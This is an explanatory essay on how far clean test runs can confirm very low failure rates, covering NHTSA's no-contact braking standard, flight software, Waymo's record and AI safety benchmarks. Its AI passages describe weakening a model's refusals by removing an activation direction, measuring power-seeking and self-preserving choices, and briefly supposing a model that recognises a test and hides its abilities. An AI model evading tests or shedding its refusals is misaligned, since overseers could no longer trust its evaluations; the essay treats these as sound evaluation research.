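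NHTSA's better answer was that nobody had designed these cars to meet the new standard. It observed that manufacturers build systems to meet whatever threshold a test sets, so it expected inconsistent results from cars built for easier tests. A manufacturer aiming for no contact could allow more room, so that small differences in timing would not cause contact. The best car's three contacts happened at about 5 km/h or less. A car braking at 0.9 g covers about 11 centimetres while losing its last 5 km/h, so the best car may have needed very little extra room.

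Several of the other sources of variation that the carmakers cited stay the same when one car repeats one test on one track. These are the age of the asphalt, the aim of the headlamps and the difference between a mannequin and a real pedestrian. A car that fails because of them would probably fail again, so NHTSA was right that more runs would not solve this. The manufacturer still has to allow for them, and for changes in the weather, which the Alliance estimated could alter stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 metres or more on the same track.

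NHTSA also based its refusal on its legal power to issue standards that require manufacturers to improve existing technology or develop new technology. A federal appeals court upheld that power in *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972). NHTSA therefore had to show that manufacturers could practicably meet the standard by the deadline, then set for September 2029, but not that any existing car already passed every test.

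Its most striking evidence came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. IIHS drove cars at a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. Only 10% of the 2023 models avoided it in every run, compared with 56% of the 2024 models. However, the tests covered a single scenario, at a speed below the standard's top speeds.

Manufacturers had also built the earlier cars to meet a much easier standard. In 2016, 20 manufacturers voluntarily committed to fitting emergency braking. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and one at 25 mph. A car could therefore hit the target at 15 mph in the faster test and still qualify. IIHS introduced a harder test in 2024 and reports that manufacturers responded, which supports the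 agency's view that they design their systems to meet whatever test applies.

### Testing without a maximum number of runs

FMVSS No. 127 sets no maximum number of runs. The Alliance objected that the agency could test a car until it failed once and then declare it non-compliant. If a car has a 1% failure rate and the runs are independent, testers have a 63% chance of seeing a failure within 100 runs. With unlimited runs, any car whose failure rate is above zero will eventually fail. This is the reverse of the case in which the regulator keeps testing a medication assistant until it passes.

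NHTSA responded mainly to another of the Alliance's complaints, that thousands of miles of driving could wear down a car's tyres before the test. The agency said that it tests cars as new and would disregard a failure caused by wear. It added that any specific limit on the number of runs would be arbitrary. Neither reply addresses a car in perfect condition that fails by chance.

In practice, time and money limit the number of runs, so the failure rate a car can have and still be likely to pass depends on the agency's testing budget. To have a 95% chance of passing 100 runs, a car needs a failure rate of about one in 1,950 or lower, compared with one in 195 for ten runs. A published number of runs would also be somewhat arbitrary, but it would let manufacturers work out what reliability they needed.

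### The risk of false braking

A manufacturer can reduce the number of contacts by making the car brake earlier or on weaker evidence. Either change may also make the car brake when no crash is imminent, and a driver following closely may then run into it. The carmakers argued that a no-contact rule would encourage such unnecessary braking. Honda gave the example of a road that curves left with a car parked on the right. The parked car is briefly straight ahead, and a system that must decide early might brake for it. Toyota added that better sensors can identify a bend or a parked car but cannot predict what the driver in front intends to do.

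Age-checking software involves the same trade-off, and the effect is easier to calculate. Suppose a program meant to keep out under-18s estimates each visitor's age from a photograph and admits anyone who appears older than some threshold. Its estimates are normally distributed around the true age, with a standard deviation of three years. A regulator tests it on 299 randomly chosen 17-year-olds and refuses approval if it admits any of them.

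Like the company behind the medication assistant, the developer needs a failure rate of about one in 5,800 to be 95% sure of passing, which here requires a threshold of 27.7 years. At that threshold, the program turns away 82% of 25-year-olds and 23% of 30-year-olds. If the regulator instead tests 1,049 people aged 17 and allows five failures, a threshold of 25.4 years gives the same chance of passing, and the program turns away 56% of 25-year-olds and 6% of 30-year-olds. The two plans are equally strict at the 1% limit, but the zero-failure plan requires a larger margin, so the program wrongly refuses more adults.

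A better program would reduce both errors. If the standard deviation were 1.5 years, the developer could pass the zero-failure test with a threshold of 22.4 and would turn away only 4% of 25-year-olds. The effect of a zero-failure rule therefore depends partly on whether developers improve the program or just raise the threshold, which takes much less work.

NHTSA expects carmakers to improve their systems. It told Honda that a system with suitable sensors can work out the shape of the road and receives more information as the car gets closer. The agency does not expect a well-designed system to brake falsely, and it refused to lower the standard to suit the poorest performers. The 2023 tests give some support to its optimism, since the best all-round car sold for less than the market average. But those tests measured whether the car avoided a dummy on a track, not how often it brakes by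 mistake on ordinary roads.

The standard includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover holes in the road during repairs. In the other, it passes between two parked vehicles. The system must not brake substantially in either test. NHTSA believes these are the most common false-braking situations but acknowledges that they do not cover every case.

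Testing two scenarios can catch a known fault but reveals little about the overall rate of false braking. A driver who covers 10,000 km a year and needs emergency braking once in ten years drives 100,000 km for each time the system is needed, and it could brake by mistake at any point in that distance. If a test fleet of thirty cars drove 10,000 km each on a representative mix of roads with no false braking, the regulator could conclude from the 300,000 km total, at 95% confidence, that the rate was below about one per 100,000 km.

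#### What the agency does about false braking after sale

NHTSA relies on its power to investigate defects and require recalls to deal with any false braking that the two tests miss. It argues that false braking takes too many forms for a fixed test, and that investigators can weigh the facts of each case. Manufacturers have already recalled cars for this fault. The Alliance considered it unfair to demand more sensitive systems and then penalise carmakers for the side effects. It compared the problem to early airbags, which injured some occupants because they inflated with so much force. NHTSA rejected the comparison because airbags needed that force to meet the standard of the time, whereas the new standard does not require a car to brake without cause.

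Manufacturers face different penalties for missed braking and false braking. A single contact in a track test violates the standard, whereas false braking usually leads to an investigation only after drivers complain. Recalls and annoyed customers give carmakers reasons to avoid false braking, but the compliance test gives them a stronger reason to avoid misses.

The standard also bans a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off, so drivers will not be able to opt out. Volkswagen submitted data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe, where such switches are legal. Over 12 million trips, only 0.2% of the cars had their systems switched off more than ten times. This suggests that those drivers found the systems tolerable, but the cars met a United Nations regulation that permits low-speed contact, so the data cannot show how drivers would react to cars tuned to avoid all contact.

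#### Whether the benefits outweigh the risk

The carmakers had no data showing that false braking would increase, and NHTSA, which called their fears speculative, had no good data either. Its cost-benefit analysis assumed that false braking would remain as common as in current cars. The agency argued that even if this assumption was wrong, additional rear-end crashes were unlikely to outweigh the benefits, which it estimated at 17 to 21 times the costs.

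That margin supports having a standard, but the carmakers were asking for a looser one. Volkswagen and Toyota proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h, which would tolerate mild failures rather than occasional ones. The agency estimated that this change would cause 2,192 more minor injuries to pedestrians each year, along with 31 more moderate injuries, three more serious ones and one more death. It valued the loss at $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the pedestrian benefits. It also considered it unacceptable for a car to strike a person at any speed. It expected further losses from collisions between vehicles but could not estimate them precisely.

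The extra benefit of the no-contact rule over this alternative is therefore much smaller than the benefit of the whole standard, so a smaller increase in false braking could cancel it. The United States had about 1.75 million rear-end crashes a year between 2016 and 2019, so a 1% increase would add 17,500 a year. Nobody has shown that the rule would cause such an increase, but the agency's comparison of total benefits and costs does not rule it out.

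### The legal position since March 2026

The Alliance challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month at the government's request. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation told the court on 23 March 2026 that it was preparing a proposal to amend parts of the rule and give manufacturers two more years to meet its most challenging requirements.

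The proposal came on 24 November 2026. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that it would move the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. In preliminary tests, 2025 models still struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". This weakens the agency's 2024 argument that the rapid improvement in the IIHS results was evidence that manufacturers could meet the original deadline.

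Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected on the same day. In its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president, Cathy Chase, called the delay unnecessary and noted that 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking. However, a car can have emergency braking and still fall far short of the no-contact standard.

NHTSA is asking for performance data on whether manufacturers can practicably meet the standard, how often cars brake unnecessarily and how dangerous unexpected braking is. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication in the Federal Register to respond. The no-contact requirement and the 2029 deadline remain in force until the agency adopts a final amendment.

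## Failure rates too low for testing to confirm

In the 2023 braking tests, many cars struck the target often enough for a few runs to reveal the weakness. Other systems must meet failure limits so low that a test of any practical length would probably show no failures, whether or not the system met the limit. The usual example is airliner flight-control software, which should fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, confirming that figure with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for a single unit running day and night.

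In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. In their test, the system runs until it has failed a chosen number of times, and it passes if the failures take long enough to arrive. At that rate, waiting for one failure would take a single unit 1.14 million years on average. If the tester accepted a 5% chance of rejecting a good system, a system with ten times the allowed failure rate would still pass more than half the time. Waiting for three failures would cut that chance to about 1% but take three times as long.

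### Attempts to shorten the test

Ten thousand copies tested at once would complete three billion hours in 34 years, but the three-failure test would still take 342 years. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Extra copies can also provide less information than their total running time would imply. Copies of one program contain the same faults, so if 10,000 of them received identical inputs from one simulated flight, they would all succeed or all fail, and the 10,000 runs would count as one trial. Each copy needs its own realistic sequence of weather, traffic and sensor faults. Using more copies for the same total hours also makes each run shorter. Three million copies running for 1,000 hours each would reach three billion hours, but none would reveal a timer that overflows after 300 days of continuous operation.

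A language model is cheap to copy and answers a question in seconds, so running the trials is much less of an obstacle, but scoring them is harder. Suppose the regulator wants the medication assistant to give a potentially deadly answer to fewer than one question in a million. That requires about three million trials without such an answer, and at ten minutes each, pharmacists would need 500,000 hours to score them. An automated scorer would be faster, but if it made the same errors about medicines as the assistant, it would miss the potentially deadly answers those errors caused.

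#### Extrapolating from repairs

Programmers usually test a program, repair each fault they find and test again, and the program tends to fail less often after each repair. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to this improvement and uses the curve to predict the failure rate after the latest repair. If the prediction were trustworthy, the tester would not need to run the final version for thousands of years.

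Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to estimate how long it would take to debug a program to their flight-control target. For a program that receives ten inputs a second, the target is about three failures per million billion inputs. One program in the experiment failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. They fitted a curve on which each repair cuts the failure rate by a constant factor, and extended it to the target. On this curve, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last one would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs, the average ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

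Even these figures assume that the improvement continues at the same pace, but in practice it slows. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives data from a command-and-control system whose average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 seconds during debugging. That improvement of less than fourfold took nearly twelve times as much accumulated testing. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them helps less.

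Littlewood considers another objection more serious for safety-critical software. The latest repair may have introduced a new fault, and the record of earlier failures cannot show how bad it is. The cautious approach is to count only the failure-free running since that repair, so the tester again has to confirm a very low failure rate from failure-free running alone.

#### Combining several versions

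Engineers protect against hardware breakdowns by installing several units and using the majority output. To apply this to software, three separate teams each write a version of the same program, so that the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. Testers would only have to confirm each version's one-in-a-million rate, and could calculate the system's failure rate from it.

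But separate teams can make the same mistake, especially where the problem is difficult. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Without assuming independence, the calculation gives almost no information. For three versions that run once a second and each fail once in a million executions, the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

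A tester also cannot establish by experiment that highly reliable versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independence would imply about three joint failures in ten billion hours. Even if the true rate were one in ten million hours, over 300 times higher, a 100-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failures. A company that used a second language model to check the medication assistant's answers would face the same difficulty. It could not multiply the two models' error rates to find how often both would be wrong, because both might have learned the same mistake from similar training data.

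### Deaths in driverless cars

Failure-rate limits for driverless cars are less extreme. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

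The 275 million miles without a death is a minimum, and even a fleet safer than human drivers could easily fail to reach it. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74% chance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die if the rate matched that of human drivers. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the simplest comparison with human drivers would take only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury.

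#### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but those miles included a death. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of crash reports, describes a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned off the road to park, and the rider fell in front of another vehicle and died in hospital. The national death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one.

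If there were only one death in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles. Lowering the bound to 1.09 would take a total of about 435 million miles with no further deaths.

The national rate is a somewhat harsh benchmark, though. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. A company that counts every crash involving its cars, but only its own mileage, should therefore compare itself with the rate per vehicle involved, which is higher. Waymo uses this kind of benchmark for injuries, adjusted for the places where its cars drive. It has not published a comparison for deaths alone because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result.

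Its evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Waymo's cars had about three, which is 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than the human benchmark. Researchers outside the company found a similar effect. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

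It would be surprising if a fleet with so few serious injuries had more deaths than human drivers. But that inference depends on an assumption about how often crashes are fatal, and Waymo's crashes are an unusual mix. In 48 of the 78 more serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Waymo's ratio of deaths to injuries could therefore be lower or higher than that of human drivers.

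#### One record for many systems

The mileage also combines many versions of the software. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that calculations like Kalra and Paddock's assume a constant failure rate. That assumption suits a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions, but companies update their software and move into new cities during testing. Developers usually expect an update to make the cars safer, but miles driven before the update cannot show that it did.

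Waymo added about 100 million miles to its driving record in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a version in use for three months would cover about 50 million miles. If nobody died, the upper bound on that version's death rate would be about six per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate. Waymo acknowledges that dividing its record by version would weaken the statistics, and it approves each new release through a separate safety review.

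The record also covers a limited range of driving. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) see the use of pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation. A death rate calculated from this record would not necessarily apply to a snowy rural highway.

Calculating a bound on a failure rate requires a count of failures as well as the mileage. Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but according to Understanding AI, the Chinese government publishes no crash data, so outsiders can't calculate a bound for the service.

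### AI safety test suites

Tests of whether language models produce harmful output are tiny by comparison. Kaur examined eight public suites, the largest with 2,100 items. Kaur's calculations use only the size of each suite and assumed harm rates, so the results describe what a test of that size could show about any model. The suites also measure different things. The largest is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and another checks whether a model refuses harmless requests.

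Zero failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives the 0.57% upper bound mentioned earlier, but a model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance of passing that test. Bringing that chance below 5% would take nearly 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight suites has.

These bounds also apply only to prompts like those in the suite. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By one measure of wording, the suites' prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. The suites imitate attackers, and most users are not attacking anything, so the 0.57% cannot serve as a harm rate for ordinary use. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks for checking whether the suites represent those any better.

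#### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur's main argument extends the earlier comparison between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% to rarer harms. Suppose a model produces harm at either an unacceptable rate p or half that rate. The chance of a clean run in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − p/2)ⁿ in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

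Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds in favour of the higher failure rate by the likelihood ratio Λ gives the updated odds. If Λ is close to 1, the result was about equally likely under either rate, so it should hardly change the odds.

With an unacceptable failure rate of one in 1,000, a run of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of producing no failures at that rate and a 77% chance at the lower rate of one in 2,000, a ratio of 0.77. After a clean run, someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should put the chance of the lower one at about 56%. The table shows how this changes with the assumed rate.

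| Unacceptable rate | Chance of a clean run on 520 prompts at that rate | Factor by which a clean run raises the odds of half that rate | Clean trials needed to double the odds | Clean trials needed to raise them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 14 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1.3 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1.03 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

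The hundredfold column applies to a regulator who starts with even odds that the model is safe and considers approving an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one.

Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the largest practical test and asks when a clean result could at least double the odds that a system fails at half the unacceptable rate rather than at the full rate. This requires an unacceptable rate of at least about 1.4 in 100,000. At exactly that rate, a system has a 25% chance of completing 100,000 trials without a failure, and a system that fails half as often has a 50% chance. As the unacceptable rate falls further, the two chances converge and a clean result becomes nearly uninformative. For an unacceptable rate of one in a million, 100,000 clean trials would improve the odds by only about 5%.

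This boundary depends somewhat on Kaur's choices. Using a model that never produced harm as the alternative, instead of one with half the rate, would lower the boundary only to about 0.7 in 100,000. The clean run is still useful because it puts an upper bound of about three in 100,000 on the failure rate. Kaur does not claim that the rate of any particular danger, such as help with making biological weapons, lies below the boundary, since nobody has measured those rates reliably.

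#### When clean results are strong evidence

The same formula shows that a clean result can be very informative if failures would otherwise be common. A model that produced harm on 1% of prompts would average about five harmful outputs on AdvBench, so seeing none would be surprising and would raise the odds of a 0.5% rate, relative to a 1% rate, fourteenfold. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless.

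At these rates, a single harmful output would still favour the 0.5% model by about seven to one, because the worse model would usually have produced more. A zero-failure rule would reject the model anyway. For rare harms, however, a single failure can be stronger evidence against a model than a clean run is for it. With 520 prompts, this happens once the unacceptable rate is below about 1.3 in 1,000. A reproducible failure also proves that the model is capable of the harm, which no number of clean trials can rule out.

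A skilled tester can make failures more common by searching for them. Suppose a team of experts could extract dangerous instructions from an unsafe model in 90% of its attempts, each lasting several days, and from an acceptable model in 10%. One unsuccessful attempt would multiply the odds that a model is acceptable by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would if the unacceptable failure rate were one in 1,000. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. A real team would have to measure its success rate on a model known to be unsafe and at least estimate it for an acceptable one. If the team succeeded equally often with both, failing on a new model would be no evidence that the model was acceptable. The calculated odds would also be too favourable if the new model recognised the test and hid what it could do.

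### What each rule reports when the limit is very low

Suppose the regulator limits potentially deadly answers to one in a million and the medication assistant gives none in 300 random trials. Under a statistical rule, the regulator must compare the limit with the upper bound on the failure rate, which is 0.99%, about 10,000 times the limit. The regulator does not approve the assistant, and anyone who reads the result can see that the test was too small to show that the assistant meets the limit.

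Under a zero-failure rule, the same 300 passes earn approval. An assistant that gave a deadly answer once in 1,000 questions would have a 74% chance of passing, and it would then receive the same certificate as one that did so once in a billion. If the regulator used a fixed list of questions instead of a random sample, it would have no bound on the failure rate to report, and a pharmacy could not learn from the certificate that the one-in-a-million limit had not been confirmed.

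Under the statistical rule, the regulator would have to refuse even a perfect assistant until someone had scored three million answers. Butler and Finelli saw only two options for life-critical software, relaxing the requirement to a level that testing can confirm or giving up on confirming it by experiment, and found neither appealing. Raising the limit to 1% would be indefensible for deadly answers about medicines. The regulator could instead keep the limit, publish the 0.99% bound, and require the company to justify the remaining factor of 10,000 with evidence beyond failure counts.

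## Estimating rare failures with more than a count

A company that must justify a one-in-a-million limit on the failure rate after a few thousand trials needs more information than a count of failures. It may know which questions are dangerous, how close the assistant came to failing on each one, how carefully developers built the assistant, or which inputs the assistant provably handles correctly. Statisticians have a method for using each kind of information, but each method replaces trials with an assumption, so a regulator's decision depends largely on whether anyone can check that assumption.

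### Testing dangerous cases more often

In importance sampling, the tester draws dangerous cases more often than they occur in use and corrects for this by weighting each failure. The weight is the probability of that case in use divided by its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of trials.

Suppose 1% of patients' questions concern high-risk drugs such as warfarin and insulin. The regulator draws 500 of these questions and 500 of the others. Each high-risk question then has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each other question has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. If the assistant fails on five high-risk questions and no others, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.02 / 1,000, or one in 10,000 questions. At that rate, an ordinary random sample of 1,000 questions would have a 90% chance of showing no failures.

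The weights come from the operational profile, so an error in the profile makes the estimate wrong. Suppose one of the five failures was on a question that patients ask 100 times as often as the regulator thought. Its correct weight is 2 instead of 0.02, and the correct estimate is (4 × 0.02 + 2) / 1,000, or about one in 480. The one wrong weight made the assistant look 21 times safer than it is, and the test results would not reveal the error.

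Even with correct weights, one in 10,000 is an estimate, not an upper bound. The other 99% of questions produced no failures in 500 trials, which puts a 95% upper bound of about 0.6% on their failure rate, so the bound on the overall rate cannot be much lower. A plain sample of 1,000 questions with no failures would have given a bound of 0.3%. Testing high-risk drugs more heavily therefore gives a more precise estimate only if failures are concentrated there, and it weakens the evidence about all other questions.

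#### Unsafe copies of language models

A tester with access to a language model's weights can calculate the probability of any answer it might give, so importance sampling also works on answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make an unsafe copy of the model, sample answers from the copy and reweight them. To make the copy, they compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction in which the two differ, and partly remove it. This weakens the model's tendency to refuse. For a request c and k answers x₁ to xₖ from the copy, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is

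(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c).

Here p is the probability that the original model gives the answer, q is the probability that the copy gives it, and h is 1 if an automated judge scores the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise.

The experiment used five small open-weight models and 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A test that ran each request once would have missed nearly all of those requests.

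Angell and colleagues then compared their estimates with the frequencies in those 10,000 answers. Importance sampling gave similar results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy at much smaller probabilities. Some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which nobody could check by ordinary sampling.

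The copy must also be unsafe in the same ways as the original. Suppose that, for one question, the medication assistant gives a harmful dose once in 10,000 answers and recommends a harmful drug combination once in 1,000. The unsafe copy gives the harmful dose half the time but the harmful combination only once in 10,000 answers. In 500 samples from the copy, the combination has a 95% chance of never appearing. The estimate is then about one in 10,000, while the true rate is 11 times higher. If the combination does appear once, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 2%, which is 18 times too high. These errors average out over many repetitions of the test, but a regulator normally sees only one.

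The results also apply only to the exact wording tested. The researchers had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 innocent rewordings of each request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording.

A high estimate could justify refusing a model, because the regulator can confirm it by sampling the original model on the same request. A low estimate is much weaker grounds for approval, since it may only mean that the copy failed in different ways from the original or that the judge missed the harm. Ray and Thakkar (2026) note in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that methods of this kind usually report a point estimate or an interval that is only approximately valid. A certificate needs an interval that is valid for the number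 of samples actually taken, which for importance sampling requires a known upper bound on the weights.

### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

An assistant can pass a trial on two queries even if it would fail one of them once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to predict failures that have not yet happened. They estimate each test query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then use the highest of these estimates to predict the highest elicitation probability among many more queries of the same kind.

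The calculation first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For each of the ten highest scores, the tester notes the share S of test queries that score at least as high, and fits a straight line through the ten points:

ln S = aψ + b.

In a deployment of n queries, the highest score should be roughly the score that a fraction 1/n of queries exceed. Setting S to 1/n gives the forecast score, ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a, and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

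The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same proportion. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. At the same rate, it would reach −2.67 at 10,000 queries and −1.78 at 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

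The claim depends on the line staying straight beyond the data. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, offers some support, because the largest values from many kinds of distribution behave this way. But a given set of queries may not come from one of those distributions, and 1,000 queries may not reach far enough into the tail. The forecast is also sensitive to a few observations. If the worst test query in the example had an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%.

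#### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries about making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In a second experiment, they used 100,000 different system prompts to set up an assistant for various jobs and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

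The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances: share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
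| Dangerous substances: chance of at least one harmful output, forecast from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: probability for the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts that usually cause one | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

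For most of the dangerous-substance forecasts, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular sentence, such as a statement of which household products to mix. This is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and checked for a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

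Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, which importance sampling could reduce. Angell and colleagues combined importance sampling with forecasting on their 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to forecast the worst risk among the rest, and the forecasts were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both parts. The second part was also only 2.3 times as large as the first, and forecasting for a deployment a thousand times larger than the evaluation would be much harder.

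The forecasts come without a confidence level, so a regulator could not use them in an acceptance criterion such as "the 95% bound must be below the limit". They also assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, but attackers change their approach when one fails. The forecasts are more useful for deciding what to investigate. If the forecast for a million queries is alarming, the regulator can demand a repair before any patient has been harmed, whereas a count of zero failures would give the regulator no reason to do so.

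### Combining a clean run with limited prior belief

Before testing begins, a regulator often has some reason to expect that a system is good, such as a careful design or a long record of similar products. A Bayesian calculation can combine this belief with the test results, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could honestly provide. When the tests produce no failures, the probabilities that the assessor made up to fill the gaps can determine the answer.

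Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. Many prior distributions are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system after testing.

For a run of n trials with no failures, Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable belief has just two possibilities. With probability θ, the system only just meets the goal. Otherwise, its failure rate is just above the limit p. A much worse system would probably have failed during the test, so the clean run would have counted strongly against it, whereas one just above the limit is the hardest to rule out. The resulting confidence that the system meets the limit is

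θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the medication assistant's failure rate has a limit of 1% and a goal of one in 1,000. A regulator who starts out 90% confident that the assistant meets the goal needs 83 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that it meets the limit. A regulator who starts at 50% needs 326 trials, and one who starts at 10% needs 569. The clean-run formula requires 299 regardless of the starting belief. For someone who accepts the starting belief, the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this particular assistant meets the limit, which the formula's 95% is not.

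#### Driverless cars

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the death rate of human drivers, for which the standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. Their goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles, and one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about failure rates below it.

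With 90% initial confidence, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. The increase is so large because it depends on a third number that the assessor must supply, the lowest death rate any car could achieve given that tyres and brakes sometimes fail. The 1.56 billion figure uses a floor of one death in a million billion miles. After a death, the least favourable belief is that a good car would be that close to perfect, which makes the death look like strong evidence of a bad one. With a floor of one death in a thousand billion miles, the requirement would be about 920 million. Nobody can measure either floor, yet the choice between them changes the requirement by more than 600 million miles.

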